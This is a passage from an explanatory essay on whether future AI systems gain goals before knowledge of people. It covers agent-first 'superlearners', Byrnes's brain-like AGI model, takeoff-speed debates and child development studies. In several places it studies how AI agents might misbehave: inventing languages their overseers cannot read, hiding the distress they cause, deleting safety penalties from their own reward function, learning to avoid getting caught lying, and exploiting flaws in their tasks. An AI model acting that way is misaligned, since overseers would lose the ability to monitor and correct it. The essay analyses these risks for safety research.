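It is also unclear what the superlearner would be rewarded for, since NVIDIA's announcement describes only the training system. The two-level scheme can't easily supply a reward, because its upper level requires feedback from people. Silver and Sutton's paper also cites an argument that a single reward signal could be enough for broad intelligence, because even a simple goal in a complex world may require many skills. Staying supplied with energy, for instance, could require an agent to explore, build and trade. But a superlearner trained this way would already be pursuing some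 other goal by the time users could correct it.

### What a superlearner would know at each stage

Ineffable's plan is the purest agent-first proposal among current research programmes. AdA also started without human data, but nobody expected it to go beyond its simulated world. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Sequoia partners Huang and Lin, describes a learner that progresses from basic motor skills to major intellectual discoveries. What the learner knew at each stage would depend on the worlds its developers built and when people appeared in them.

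The agent would start out knowing nothing, then learn how its body or controls work and how objects behave, as AdA did. If the simulation contained other learners, it could learn to compete and cooperate with them, perhaps with as little understanding of minds as the hide-and-seek agents had.

A group of such learners might also develop a language. In the discussion of his post, Byrnes notes that small groups of people have invented grammatical languages from scratch, and he expects an AI that learns as the brain does to have the same ability. Such a language would help the agents coordinate but would contain no information about people. Their developers might be unable to read it, in which case they would lose one way of checking the agents' plans.

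The learner could next make discoveries in fields where human behavior hardly matters, such as mathematics or the design of materials. It might be superhuman at these without knowing that people exist. Medicine and economics would be different, because their results depend on what patients and customers do. Developers who wanted a useful product would eventually have to let the learner interact with people or read their writing.

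A learner that was already good at discovery might learn about people quickly. It would also learn about computers, reinforcement learning and AI companies from human text, which would help it work out its own situation. The agent-first stage could therefore last through years of simulated training and then end after a short period of reading. The goals the learner had acquired by then would not necessarily change, because an agent can learn what people want without coming to want the same things.

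One safety benefit Silver and Sutton hope for in their 2025 paper is that an agent will recognise when its behaviour causes concern or distress, and change it. A superlearner just out of simulation could not do this, because it would not know what human distress looked like. Once it had learned this, it could use the knowledge either to stop causing distress or to keep people from noticing the cause.

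## Byrnes's brain-like AGI: goals from reward, not imitation

Ineffable's superlearner would begin with no knowledge and learn from reward. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks the human brain already works this way, with a reward function that evolved. He imagines a brain-like AGI that could invent a science or carry out a big project. Its developers might copy the brain's methods or discover them independently, and it wouldn't have to simulate neurons or share human drives. Byrnes studies it as a danger to prepare for and doesn't recommend building it.

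### A brain in two parts

*Two subsystems* (Byrnes, revised 2026), a chapter of his online series on brain-like AGI safety, divides the brain by whether each part learns from scratch. The learning subsystem does, and it makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its connections start out more or less random, so at first it may do little more than make the body twitch. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely set by the genes. For example, it produces goosebumps in the cold, and it starts to reward the cortex for finding food when the body is short of it.

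People and squirrels could have similar learning subsystems and still learn to do very different things, because their brainstems might reward different things, such as high social status in people and burying nuts in squirrels. Byrnes compares this to a learning algorithm that becomes good at chess with one reward signal and good at Go with another.

The division also explains why the brain processes visual input twice. A dark shape that grows in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a diving bird, and the mouse has to run the first time it sees one. Its genes can't connect the running response to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and nobody can say in advance which of its neurons will represent such a shape. A second visual system in the brainstem detects the shape without learning.

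For the same reason, the steering subsystem has no direct access to concepts such as debt or popularity, which exist only in the learned part. If people have an innate drive to be kind to friends, their genes must produce it without specifying the concept of a friend.

Byrnes also compares how much of the brain the telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, takes up in different species. It accounts for 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in some parrots, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. These figures fit his view that flexible intelligence needs a large learning subsystem, though they don't measure how much of the cortex is blank at birth. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his account a "remarkable synthesis" of the literature. Byrnes presents the details as hypotheses, not as the consensus of neuroscientists.

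### From a thought to an action

In Byrnes's model, the cortex proposes thoughts, including plans such as walking to the bakery for a cake. Other learned circuits predict each thought's consequences, such as whether it would lead to food. The brain has to weigh these predictions against each other, so it combines them into a single judgement of how good the thought is. If the thought scores well, it persists and the body acts on it; otherwise, another thought replaces it.

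The scores come from past reward. A child who has never tasted cake has no particular desire for it. At the first bite, innate taste circuits trigger a reward, and the brain raises the value of the thoughts that came just before. Later, when the child sees a cake, eating it seems like a good idea, and eventually so does a plan to buy one.

Suppose the bakery plan now has a value of 0.6 and staying on the sofa has a value of 0.4. The person walks to the bakery and finds it closed. The update rule from the maze example, with a correction size of 0.5, lowers the plan's value from 0.6 to 0.3, so next time the person stays on the sofa.

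Each part of this process has a counterpart in reinforcement learning. The cortex contains the world model and serves as the actor, which proposes actions. The circuits that score the cortex's thoughts are the critic, and the steering subsystem supplies the reward function. Byrnes therefore classes brain-like AGI as actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he says that its safety problems would have more in common with MuZero's than with a language model's. The algorithm he has in mind doesn't exist yet. It would keep learning for as long as it ran, and it could carry out long plans in the real world even when rewards were rare.

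### Copying people and wanting to copy them

When a language model learns to predict the next word of a text, it also learns to write that word. Byrnes calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior", because nothing like it happens in a brain. A person who predicts what someone will say is predicting sounds. Saying the same words requires commands to the larynx, and no simple rule converts the predicted sounds into those commands.

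People do imitate each other, but Byrnes thinks they do it because they want to, and that this desire comes from reward. A teenager may take up skateboarding after seeing someone they admire do it, but may be less likely to if they despise the skateboarder.

One commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* objected that children seem to absorb a lot from their culture without wanting to, including the idea that hidden objects still exist. Byrnes replied that newly hatched chicks behave as if they know this without having met another animal. He added that kindness can't be an assumption that children absorb, since people in every culture know they could be mean instead. The commenter conceded that motivation comes from the steering subsystem, but still thought early imitation might shape social drives.

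When a language model writes a clever step in a proof, Byrnes thinks 99% of the explanation is that a person might have written it in similar circumstances. When a brain-like AGI writes one, the step is part of a plan that it wants to carry out because of past rewards. Only the language model acquires human habits and preferences along with its skill.

He supports the figure of 99% with a partly made-up example. A network with random settings has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a certain difficult proof. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, and all later training raises it to 30%. One can measure each contribution in bits, where each bit is a doubling of the chance of success:

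pretraining: log₂(0.001 / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156 bits

later training: log₂(0.3 / 0.001) ≈ 8 bits

Pretraining then accounts for about 95% of the total, but the last 8 bits still turn a model that almost always fails into one that often succeeds.

### How much reinforcement learning adds in 2026

Developers have greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning since then, but Byrnes defended the same view in July in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026). He cites a guess that reinforcement learning takes about 20% of training compute. It also gives the model far less information per hour of computing than pretraining does, because a model can learn something from every word of a text but may learn only whether a long attempt succeeded. Models also still write out their reasoning in mostly readable language, which he takes as a sign that imitation remains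 dominant, since reinforcement learning on correct answers doesn't require readable reasoning.

The experiments he cites are less clear. In one, a model without this reinforcement learning could generally solve the same problems as the trained version if it had up to about 1,000 tries. But Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer training let models solve problems that the original model never solved, no matter how many times it tried. Byrnes suspects that these problems need many steps in a row. If the original model gets each of 20 steps right 10% of the time, it solves the whole problem once in 10²⁰ attempts on average. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it solves the problem 36% of the time, although it has learned no new kind of step. He also warns that all these studies used older, open models.

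Several commenters argued that the amount of information is the wrong thing to measure. One noted that pretraining teaches a model which pastry a certain bakery is known for, which has no bearing on safety, while the model's goals may take up very little information. A small amount of reinforcement learning could therefore change what matters most for safety. Byrnes largely agreed. He has fairly good evidence that language models get most of their knowledge from imitation, but much weaker evidence about where their goals come from.

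### The ice-cream queue

Byrnes uses an example to separate "is" from "ought". Suppose an agent with no social drives sees a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. It can work out what Ahmed wants and believes. It also learns that people who wait there get ice cream after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. These facts don't make the agent want to join the queue unless it already wants ice cream.

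The same is true of facts about minds. A hunter may predict an animal's behavior in order to kill it, and a soldier may do the same with an enemy. Most people who see Ahmed also feel something, such as sympathy if he looks sad or a wish to do what everyone else is doing. Byrnes attributes these reactions to innate social drives, and thinks they feel so natural that people mistake them for part of understanding.

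Byrnes's main evidence that an intelligent mind can know what people feel without caring is high-functioning sociopaths, who understand language and other people well but seem to lack some of the usual social drives. He also mentions psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths empathy and found that they had taught them to fake it. These cases don't show how common such minds would be among AIs, which depends on the rewards developers choose.

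The example also bears on whether goals or knowledge come first. A brain-like AGI could learn about people without text, by watching them as the agent watches Ahmed. How soon it did so would depend partly on its innate drives, which *Two subsystems* sorts into three groups.

| Kind of drive | Examples | Would developers include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, perhaps attention to people and language | Yes, or the system won't work |
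| Other human drives | Compassion, guilt, loyalty, hunger, fear of spiders | Only if they work out how and choose to |
| Drives unlike any animal's | Raising a company's bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | Yes, by default |

Byrnes suspects that curiosity alone would be too undirected, because an agent might keep finding patterns in clouds and ignore people. Newborn babies seem to have a brainstem mechanism that draws their attention to faces, and he expects AGI to need something similar early in training. If he is right, a brain-like AGI would gain social knowledge almost from the start, long before it could pursue difficult goals. But no such mechanism would draw its attention to its own training, so it might still become competent well before it gained situational awareness.

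### Why he expects ruthlessness

In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, Byrnes (2026) extended his conclusion to any AGI that chooses its actions mainly through reinforcement learning or by searching for plans. Such an agent becomes competent by finding whatever scores well on its reward function, which developers have to write in code. If nothing in that function makes human welfare valuable in itself, the agent has no reason to care about people except as they help or hinder it.

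Byrnes accepts the objection that trained agents don't pursue reward perfectly and may want a mixture of things, but he thinks it changes little. An agent that wanted paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips. An agent is ruthless, in his sense, if it doesn't care at all whether people live or die.

DreamerV3 is also ruthless by that definition, but it is harmless because it can't affect anyone and barely accounts for anything beyond the next minute. To do serious harm, a ruthless agent would also need long-term goals and power over people. Byrnes expects developers to provide both, because they want agents that can do difficult things in the real world. This seems likely, but it is a prediction about what companies will build and doesn't follow from how reinforcement learning works.

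Others expect laws and markets to restrain an indifferent AGI, because cooperation is usually the best way to get things done. Byrnes thinks this would work at first but fail once AGIs were numerous and capable enough to run the world on their own, because they would no longer benefit from cooperating with people.

Even a reward function that includes human welfare can fail, because the critic learns only from rewards that have already occurred. Suppose developers add a penalty for human distress, but the agent has never seen anyone distressed. The penalty has not yet affected the agent's goals, so if the agent learns that it can edit its reward function, it may delete the penalty as a useless constraint. This is a form of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. To make this edit, an agent has to know that it has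 a reward function and where to find it. An agent-first system would lack that knowledge, which would give its developers some time to let the penalty take effect.

Byrnes assumes for the sake of argument that early systems would misbehave visibly. He doubts this would help much, because developers usually respond by blocking the particular behaviour, which leaves the agent as indifferent to people as before.

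### Could developers copy human kindness?

Byrnes bases his hope for a solution on human kindness, as he did in his reply to LeCun. He guesses that genes build compassion and respect for norms into the brain's reward function with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. Finding that code is one of his main research interests.

The obvious substitutes reward an agent for what it visibly does. A penalty for lying applies only when someone detects the lie, so Byrnes expects it to teach the agent not to get caught rather than not to lie. He thinks the human reward function avoids this by responding to a person's thoughts as well as their behaviour. Such a function would be hard to program for the same reason it is hard to encode in genes, which is that the relevant thoughts would be somewhere in a learned network with no labels.

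A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* suggested that developers would train a second network to score behaviour from human examples, as they do for language models. Byrnes answers that this works for language models because the training changes them only a little. Developers often penalise the model for moving too far from what it learned in pretraining, so the training selects among behaviours the model already has. A brain-like AGI would start with no such behaviours, and reinforcement learning would have to build all of them. With that much optimisation, the agent would exploit the scoring network's mistakes, as it would with a frozen cost network in LeCun's design.

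Byrnes acknowledges the objection that when developers push a language model too hard against such a judge, it may just repeat a word like "bean" over and over, which is harmless. He replies that today's reinforcement learning methods are weak, and that a method good enough to produce an agent that could plan a moon landing would produce a capable agent with strange goals rather than a broken one. Nobody can test this yet, because no such method exists.

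Another objection is that groups of kind AGIs might outcompete groups whose members betray each other, much as cooperation may have helped early humans. Byrnes replies that competition can favour kind AGIs only after someone has built one. Evolution found human drives by trying out vast numbers of brains. He cites an estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that implies evolution used about as much computation as training GPT-5 a quadrillion times. Developers have enough computation to search over only a few settings, so they would already need to know most of what makes an AGI kind. Their one advantage over evolution is that they can choose an AGI's drives directly.

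### Language models on the same path

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt rejected the sharp line between the two kinds of system. He argued that both MuZero and language models are products of machine learning, and that methods for interpreting networks, training them on feedback and controlling them should carry over from one to the other. He also expects that anyone returning to a MuZero-like design would probably use language models as a component. SIMA 2 already combines a language model with learning from experience. If brain-like AGI developed in the same way, the agent-first order would not apply.

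Training on reward could also make language models more like brain-like AGI. Byrnes thinks a model learns a lot of friendly behaviour in pretraining, and that most of it is sincere because friendly behaviour in human writing usually is. Training on human ratings then removes rude and incoherent behaviour, but it can't distinguish a reliably friendly model from one that would turn on its users given the chance, since both receive the same ratings. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers rewards success by any means, so he expects it to dilute the sincere friendliness.

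Levoso, a commenter on one of Byrnes's 2026 posts, suggested that an optimist would expect the opposite, since a model that began by imitating people might keep human-like goals even as it became much better at achieving them. The record so far is mixed. Byrnes points to more lying and cheating in models with more reinforcement learning. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 exploited flaws in its tasks, but that Claude 4 did this much less after the company worked on the problem. Byrnes accepts that developers can reduce the cheating they can see, and worries more about the cheating they can't. He says he doesn't know how quickly the friendliness would fade.

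Byrnes also doubts that language models will become AGI. He gave one reason in the title of a March post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He argues that a model trained on the diaries of a thousand people learning a branch of mathematics may learn the mathematics, but not how to go on building new fields of its own, as humanity has done over centuries. Levoso objected that this describes a model that imitates people badly, since people invent things and a good enough imitator would too.

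Language models have produced new mathematics, including a result on the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Byrnes regards such results as small additions that mathematicians can understand with the concepts they already have. This makes his position harder to test, because he finds it difficult to say what future models will be unable to do. If language models do gain continual learning, he expects it to need a steady source of correction, such as reward, which would gradually replace the influence of human text. A language model could then learn about people first and still end up with the goals he fears.

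### Who is building brain-inspired systems

In a July 2026 post, Byrnes lists the organisations he thinks are trying to build AGI by these methods. Ineffable Intelligence, LeCun's AMI Labs and Richard Sutton's Oak Lab work on reinforcement learning and search. Numenta and Astera, where Byrnes is a research fellow, focus on the brain. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, he discusses why brain-inspired approaches might be the most plausible route to AGI.

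Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of Numenta, also divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that supplies drives, but he doesn't expect AGI to cause catastrophic accidents. The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Numenta, has built an open-source system called Monty based on his theory of the cortex. Monty learns an object's shape by moving a sensor over it. In tests published in 2025, it had to recognise household objects and work out which way they were facing.

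Recognising a mug from an unfamiliar angle is a small part of what Byrnes's learning subsystem does. His design also needs a critic that learns from innate rewards and a planner that can pursue a goal for months, and Monty's object tests measured neither. DreamerV3 is closer to this design because it has a world model, an actor and a critic, but it is limited to short-term goals.

Byrnes thinks researchers could plausibly understand the learning subsystem well enough to build AGI within a decade or two, though it might take longer. They could use it without understanding human social drives, because a simple reward, such as a company's bank balance, would be enough to start training.

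## Whether brain-like AGI would arrive suddenly

Byrnes thinks researchers may need a decade or two to work out how the brain learns, but he expects the last stage to be very fast. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that a small group will turn an obscure research method into artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, within about two years. Most AI safety researchers expect this rise, known as takeoff, to be slower and to start from language models. The speed matters for the order in which AI gains goals and knowledge, because a sudden takeoff would leave little time between the first agent that pursues goals well and one that also understands people and its own training.

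### The chain of claims

Byrnes's forecast has four steps:

1. Human intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning algorithm that language models lack.
2. The algorithm needs little computing power, about as much as one gaming graphics card provides, even for training.
3. Because it doesn't copy human text, it has to climb to human level from nothing, and that climb is most of the work.
4. Once it does anything impressive, only 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years, separate it from ASI.

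His evidence for a simple algorithm is the human cortex. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and he thinks they all run more or less the same algorithm. The genes that describe the brain take up little space and changed little after humans split from chimpanzees, yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. Dozens of theories about the cortex contradict each other. So a powerful learning algorithm exists that nobody has yet written down. It may not be simple, though, since even a small genome has room for many separate tricks.

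The estimate of computing power rests largely on Byrnes's own views about what the brain computes. He expects training to take a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the new system would take about 2 × 10²². Ten H100s, a common data-centre chip, can together perform about 10¹⁶ operations per second:

2 × 10²² ÷ 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 23 days

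This roughly agrees with the couple of weeks he expects. One commenter put the brain's computation over a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, fifteen times as much, but even that much computation cost only about $200,000 in 2025. Another commenter doubted that the number of operations is the right measure, because the brain's strength may lie in its vast number of long-distance connections, which graphics cards handle badly.

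The claim that usefulness comes late depends on how the system learns. A language model quickly reaches human level on familiar tasks by copying people, but has trouble going further. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did starting from random moves, and would attract little attention until it could do something language models couldn't. Byrnes thinks any obstacle that might keep it from superintelligence, such as difficulty with language, would already have kept it from being useful. Once it was useful, developers could add neurons, speed it up or run many copies that share what they learn. He doubts anyone would deploy a weak version first.

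Byrnes's forecast of a sudden arrival depends above all on early versions of the algorithm being nearly useless. A simple algorithm that needs little compute can still improve slowly, through years of weak but useful versions. Needing little compute may even make such versions more likely. If the finished algorithm can run on one graphics card, a version a thousand times less efficient could run in a large data centre, and someone might build that first.

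It doesn't require AI to improve itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. *AI 2027*, a forecast based on language models, estimates that getting from impressive AI to ASI would take millions of person-years of work, so only a huge workforce of AI researchers could do it quickly. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low. If the work divides evenly, a hundred people could do 30 person-years of it in under four months, but a million person-years would take them ten thousand years.

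### Would weaker versions come first?

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, expects a gradual takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. In Byrnes's account of the argument, an AI that reasons worse than people could compensate by working faster and in greater numbers. It would then change the economy before it reached human level, and by that point its developers would have already made many of the easy improvements that Byrnes expects to come at the end.

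Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff would require a bottleneck that lets the AI do impressive things but keeps it short of ASI through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. He adds that once researchers understand the brain in outline, they can look up the details in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

Ryan Greenblatt, in a long comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, suggests that the bottleneck is efficiency. The first version of brain-like AGI might need a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts. By the lifetime estimate above, that is 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or fifteen times GPT-4's training, which is affordable for a large company but not for a basement team. Greenblatt expects that reaching the brain's efficiency from there would take a while, even with the neuroscience papers. Someone with a large cluster would have automated big parts of AI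 research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

He also thinks a simple idea can take years to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet getting there took many years of research. Go programs, too, spent years passing through the human range, and some played quite well by imitating people. Greenblatt estimates that AlphaZero gained two to four standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase in computing. He places a skilled player about 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5 above it. At a rate of 3 per tenfold increase, closing that gap of 5.5 takes

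10^(5.5 ÷ 3) ≈ 68 times the computing.

Greenblatt expects a gain of only about 1.2 per tenfold increase in computing when AI reaches the level of top humans in general. At that rate, the same gap would take about 38,000 times as much computing.

Greenblatt's other main argument is that developers can mix imitation into almost any kind of AI. A brain-like system that also trained on a huge amount of human data would become useful earlier, at a lower level of ability, and this would smooth out the takeoff. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means, and a reflex to repeat his words would hinder her learning. Greenblatt answers that language models do more than repeat, since training on assorted code makes them better at many other things.

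Greenblatt seems right about what developers will do. They added human data to SIMA 2 and to the Minecraft agents that followed DreamerV3 because it helped. Byrnes also replies that a mixture no better than a language model doesn't count, because his forecast starts only when the new system does impressive things that language models can't. This reply defends his forecast but makes it harder to test, because he can say that any weak but useful version isn't the new paradigm yet.

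Greenblatt expects a takeoff of six months to a few years but doesn't rule out a sudden one. He gives about a 3% chance to the basement scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from unimpressive AI to ASI in under two weeks. He gives about a 10% chance to a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research. He also counts the huge investment in AI as evidence for the gradual view, by about two to one, which would move a person who started with even odds to a one-in-three chance for the sudden view.

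### One algorithm or twenty?

Another commenter doubted that the brain has a single central algorithm. Evolution works in small steps and generally keeps those that help, so the brain's methods probably consist of many innovations that were each useful alone. If there are twenty such innovations, researchers might find a few and build a mediocre AGI, perhaps very expensive to run or no more capable than an unskilled worker. They might then spend years finding the rest.

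Byrnes answers that a partial copy of the brain would do less than language models already do, so it would impress nobody. Another participant's comparison with the steam engine supports him. Engineers developed the engine through a series of cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last piece is in place. The comparison applies only to researchers who copy the brain. Those who design their own learner, as Silver and LeCun do, are more like evolution and would probably pass through useful intermediate stages.

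Researchers may also have found the core of intelligence already. A sceptical commenter noted that several newer network designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another commenter, who had built models of a different part of the brain, thought the cortex does roughly what a transformer does and expected AGI to be a language model with some additions. If that is right, there is no separate paradigm to arrive suddenly, and AGI would gain self-knowledge before goals.

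### The July 2026 addition

In July 2026 Byrnes added a note to his forecast about the common belief that language models became vastly more efficient through a long series of small discoveries. He calls this belief somewhat misleading and refers readers to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026). If every kind of AI improves through such a series, a brain-like system would also have years of discoveries ahead of it.

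His main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested key innovations in small experiments and could account for a factor of less than ten. They estimated from the literature that other innovations contributed another factor of less than ten. Most of the remaining gain came from a few changes whose advantage grows with scale, above all the switch to the transformer.

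Suppose a transformer is 5 times as efficient as the older design in a small model and 50 times as efficient in a large one. A developer who switches to the transformer and then only adds computing power will appear to have made tenfold algorithmic progress without changing the algorithm again. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer, the core learning algorithm has improved by less than a factor of ten since 2018.

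He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2. He roughly attributes the saving to factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the hardware and 8 from better data. A brain-like system would not depend on carefully chosen text, so the gain from better data would hardly apply. Its cheap training runs would also let researchers find the other improvements faster.

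MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is evidence on the other side. It estimates that the computing needed to match an earlier model's abilities fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. That figure includes later training stages such as reinforcement learning, which Byrnes doesn't count as efficiency. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argued that he should count them, because a small model with this training can match a larger one without it.

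Algorithmic gains that grow with scale may also support Greenblatt more than Byrnes. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the most effective innovations in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, work best at large scale. If the same is true of a new learning algorithm, its advantage will first appear on a large computing cluster. Byrnes, however, considers the history of language models weak evidence either way.

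### The Riemann hypothesis and the limits of language models

A common objection to Byrnes is that if a much better kind of AI were possible, someone would have found it by now. In 2025 he replied with an analogy to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had proved it, even though a proof would have earned a million dollars and lasting fame. He suggested that a proof could be hard to find and still be elegant.

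On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

The proof supports Byrnes's point that a long-standing problem can be solved with little warning. A week earlier, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). But the proof is still far from simple. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and one number theorist said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge expects others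 to simplify it massively.

The proof is harder to reconcile with Byrnes's view of language models as useful research tools, in the same category as search engines and programming libraries. Alpöge says he guided the work towards the right problem, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that the work took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Other results needed much less help. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

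Byrnes wrote in 2025 that language models would never become ASI, whatever training developers added. Early in 2026 he made the claim more precise, telling Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he no longer says they will "plateau", because a system can keep improving at some things and never manage others. He also admitted that he would probably not have guessed language models would become so capable.

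His March post is about the same limit he describes now, that language models can't go on building new fields of their own. They might invent a new mathematical concept, but it would stay in the context window (the text a model can take in at once) and would not enter the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). He doubts they could keep building on it for months.

Progress has not stalled in general. METR still finds rapid gains, although models do less well at work that no program can check, such as designing new AI evaluations. This fits Byrnes's narrower claim, but it also fits the view that models will simply take longer to master such work. A more decisive test, from his 2025 post, is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help.

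### If a language model invents the successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the sudden-takeoff view, sees the Riemann proof as a warning. Mowshowitz quotes him as arguing that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can reliably test, including building better AI.

A team of language-model agents could write a new learning algorithm, train a small system with it, measure how fast the system learns, and revise the algorithm. If Byrnes is right that brain-like AI needs little computing power, the agents could run thousands of these trials at once, which makes it more likely that language models will find the successor. But he also claims that early versions look unimpressive, and in that case the agents would be less likely to find it because they would have no rising scores to guide them. If the scores did rise steadily, people could also see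 the successor coming.

Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the new paradigm was probably 5 to 25 years away, based partly on the recent pace of research. It could arrive much sooner if language models do the research. In that case, it would also be more likely to appear at a large company than in a small private project, because large companies have the most AI agents and chips. Byrnes says he might not care who invents it, since he is concerned with what happens afterwards. An agent trained only on reward would not be any kinder if a language model had designed it.

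The inventor could still affect what the successor knows. If language models taught it about people and AI, or developers built a language model into it, as they did with SIMA 2, it would follow the knowledge-first order. If the agents started it from random settings, it could follow the agent-first order, though perhaps only until it had access to text, as with Ineffable's superlearner. Byrnes imagines an ASI that has never encountered cryptocurrency but understands it better than any human expert after a day of study.

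## Children: the order of goals, self-knowledge and lying

Nobody has built the brain-like AGI that Byrnes describes, so a child is the nearest thing to it that anyone can observe. Psychologists know roughly when children begin to pursue goals, recognise themselves and understand what other people believe, although babies are hard to test and some famous results have not held up in later studies.

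### Goals in the first two years

Babies first reach for objects at about three to five months, according to *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions* (Corbetta and Fagard, 2017). Means-end action is a stronger sign of a goal, because the child does one thing to achieve another. According to *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development*, the simplest cases, such as choosing a lever, appear at five to six months, and babies pull a string or cloth to bring a toy closer at seven to nine months.

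Some of these successes may not involve a goal. A baby who has often seen a toy move after a tug may pull the cloth out of habit. To test this, researchers offer several strings, only one of which is connected to the toy, and young infants find it very hard to choose the right one. *The emergence of use of a rake-like tool* adds that even a small tug on a cloth moves the toy, which catches the baby's eye and may bring the toy within reach. When there was a gap between a rake and the toy, so that a careless tug achieved nothing, children showed real understanding of the tool only after about 18 months of age.

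Babies begin to notice other people's goals at about the age when they start to pursue their own. *Infant action understanding* reports that by five to six months they attend to what someone is reaching for. Their own experience helps them understand what others are doing. In *Shifting goals*, 10-month-olds learned to fetch a toy with a cane and then watched someone else use one. They looked longer when the person went for a new toy than when the person used a new cane, which suggests that they understood what the cane was for. Babies who had only watched canes in use did not show this pattern. This fits LeCun's suggestion that an agent could use a model of itself as a template for modelling others.

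### The mark test

Children recognise themselves in a mirror later. The psychologist Gordon Gallup put a red spot on a chimpanzee's forehead and watched whether the animal reached for the spot when it saw its reflection. In 1972 Amsterdam adapted the test for infants by having mothers dab rouge on the side of their child's nose. Children start to touch the mark, or look embarrassed, between 18 and 24 months, according to *Just Before I Recognize Myself*. In the version described in *A longitudinal study of the emerging self*, the child first looks in the mirror without a mark, and the parent then wipes the child's nose with a cloth that has lipstick hidden on it. Comparing the two stages shows whether the child touches its face because of the mark.

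The usual age for passing the mark test comes mostly from studies in places where children grow up with mirrors. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* cites research in which only two of 82 children in rural Kenya passed. The others may have lacked experience with mirrors or seen no reason to touch the mark.

A child who passes knows what it looks like. Situational awareness is a different kind of self-knowledge. For a child, it would include knowing that adults watch its behaviour and try to change it. The experiments on lying test for that knowledge more directly.

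### Sally, Anne and false beliefs

In the best-known false-belief task, Anne takes Sally's ball out of a box and hides it under a basket while Sally is away. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* explains that when children are asked where Sally will look, three-year-olds usually choose the basket and five-year-olds usually choose the box.

Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies of such tasks. At 30 months, children were wrong more than 80% of the time. Guessing would have made them wrong only half the time, so they were mostly choosing the object's real location. They were right about half the time at 44 months and reliably better than chance from 48 months. The odds of a correct answer rose 2.94 times with each year of age. Since the odds were even at 44 months, a year later they were 2.94 to 1, and the share of correct answers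 was

2.94 ÷ (1 + 2.94) ≈ 75%.

Children also did better when the experimenter presented the move as a deliberate trick, but this helped younger and older children about equally, so the age difference remained.

In another version, a child opens a crayon box and finds sweets inside. The experimenter then asks what the child had expected to find. Wellman and colleagues found that young children were as wrong about their own earlier beliefs as about someone else's. This part of self-knowledge seems to develop together with social knowledge, not before it.

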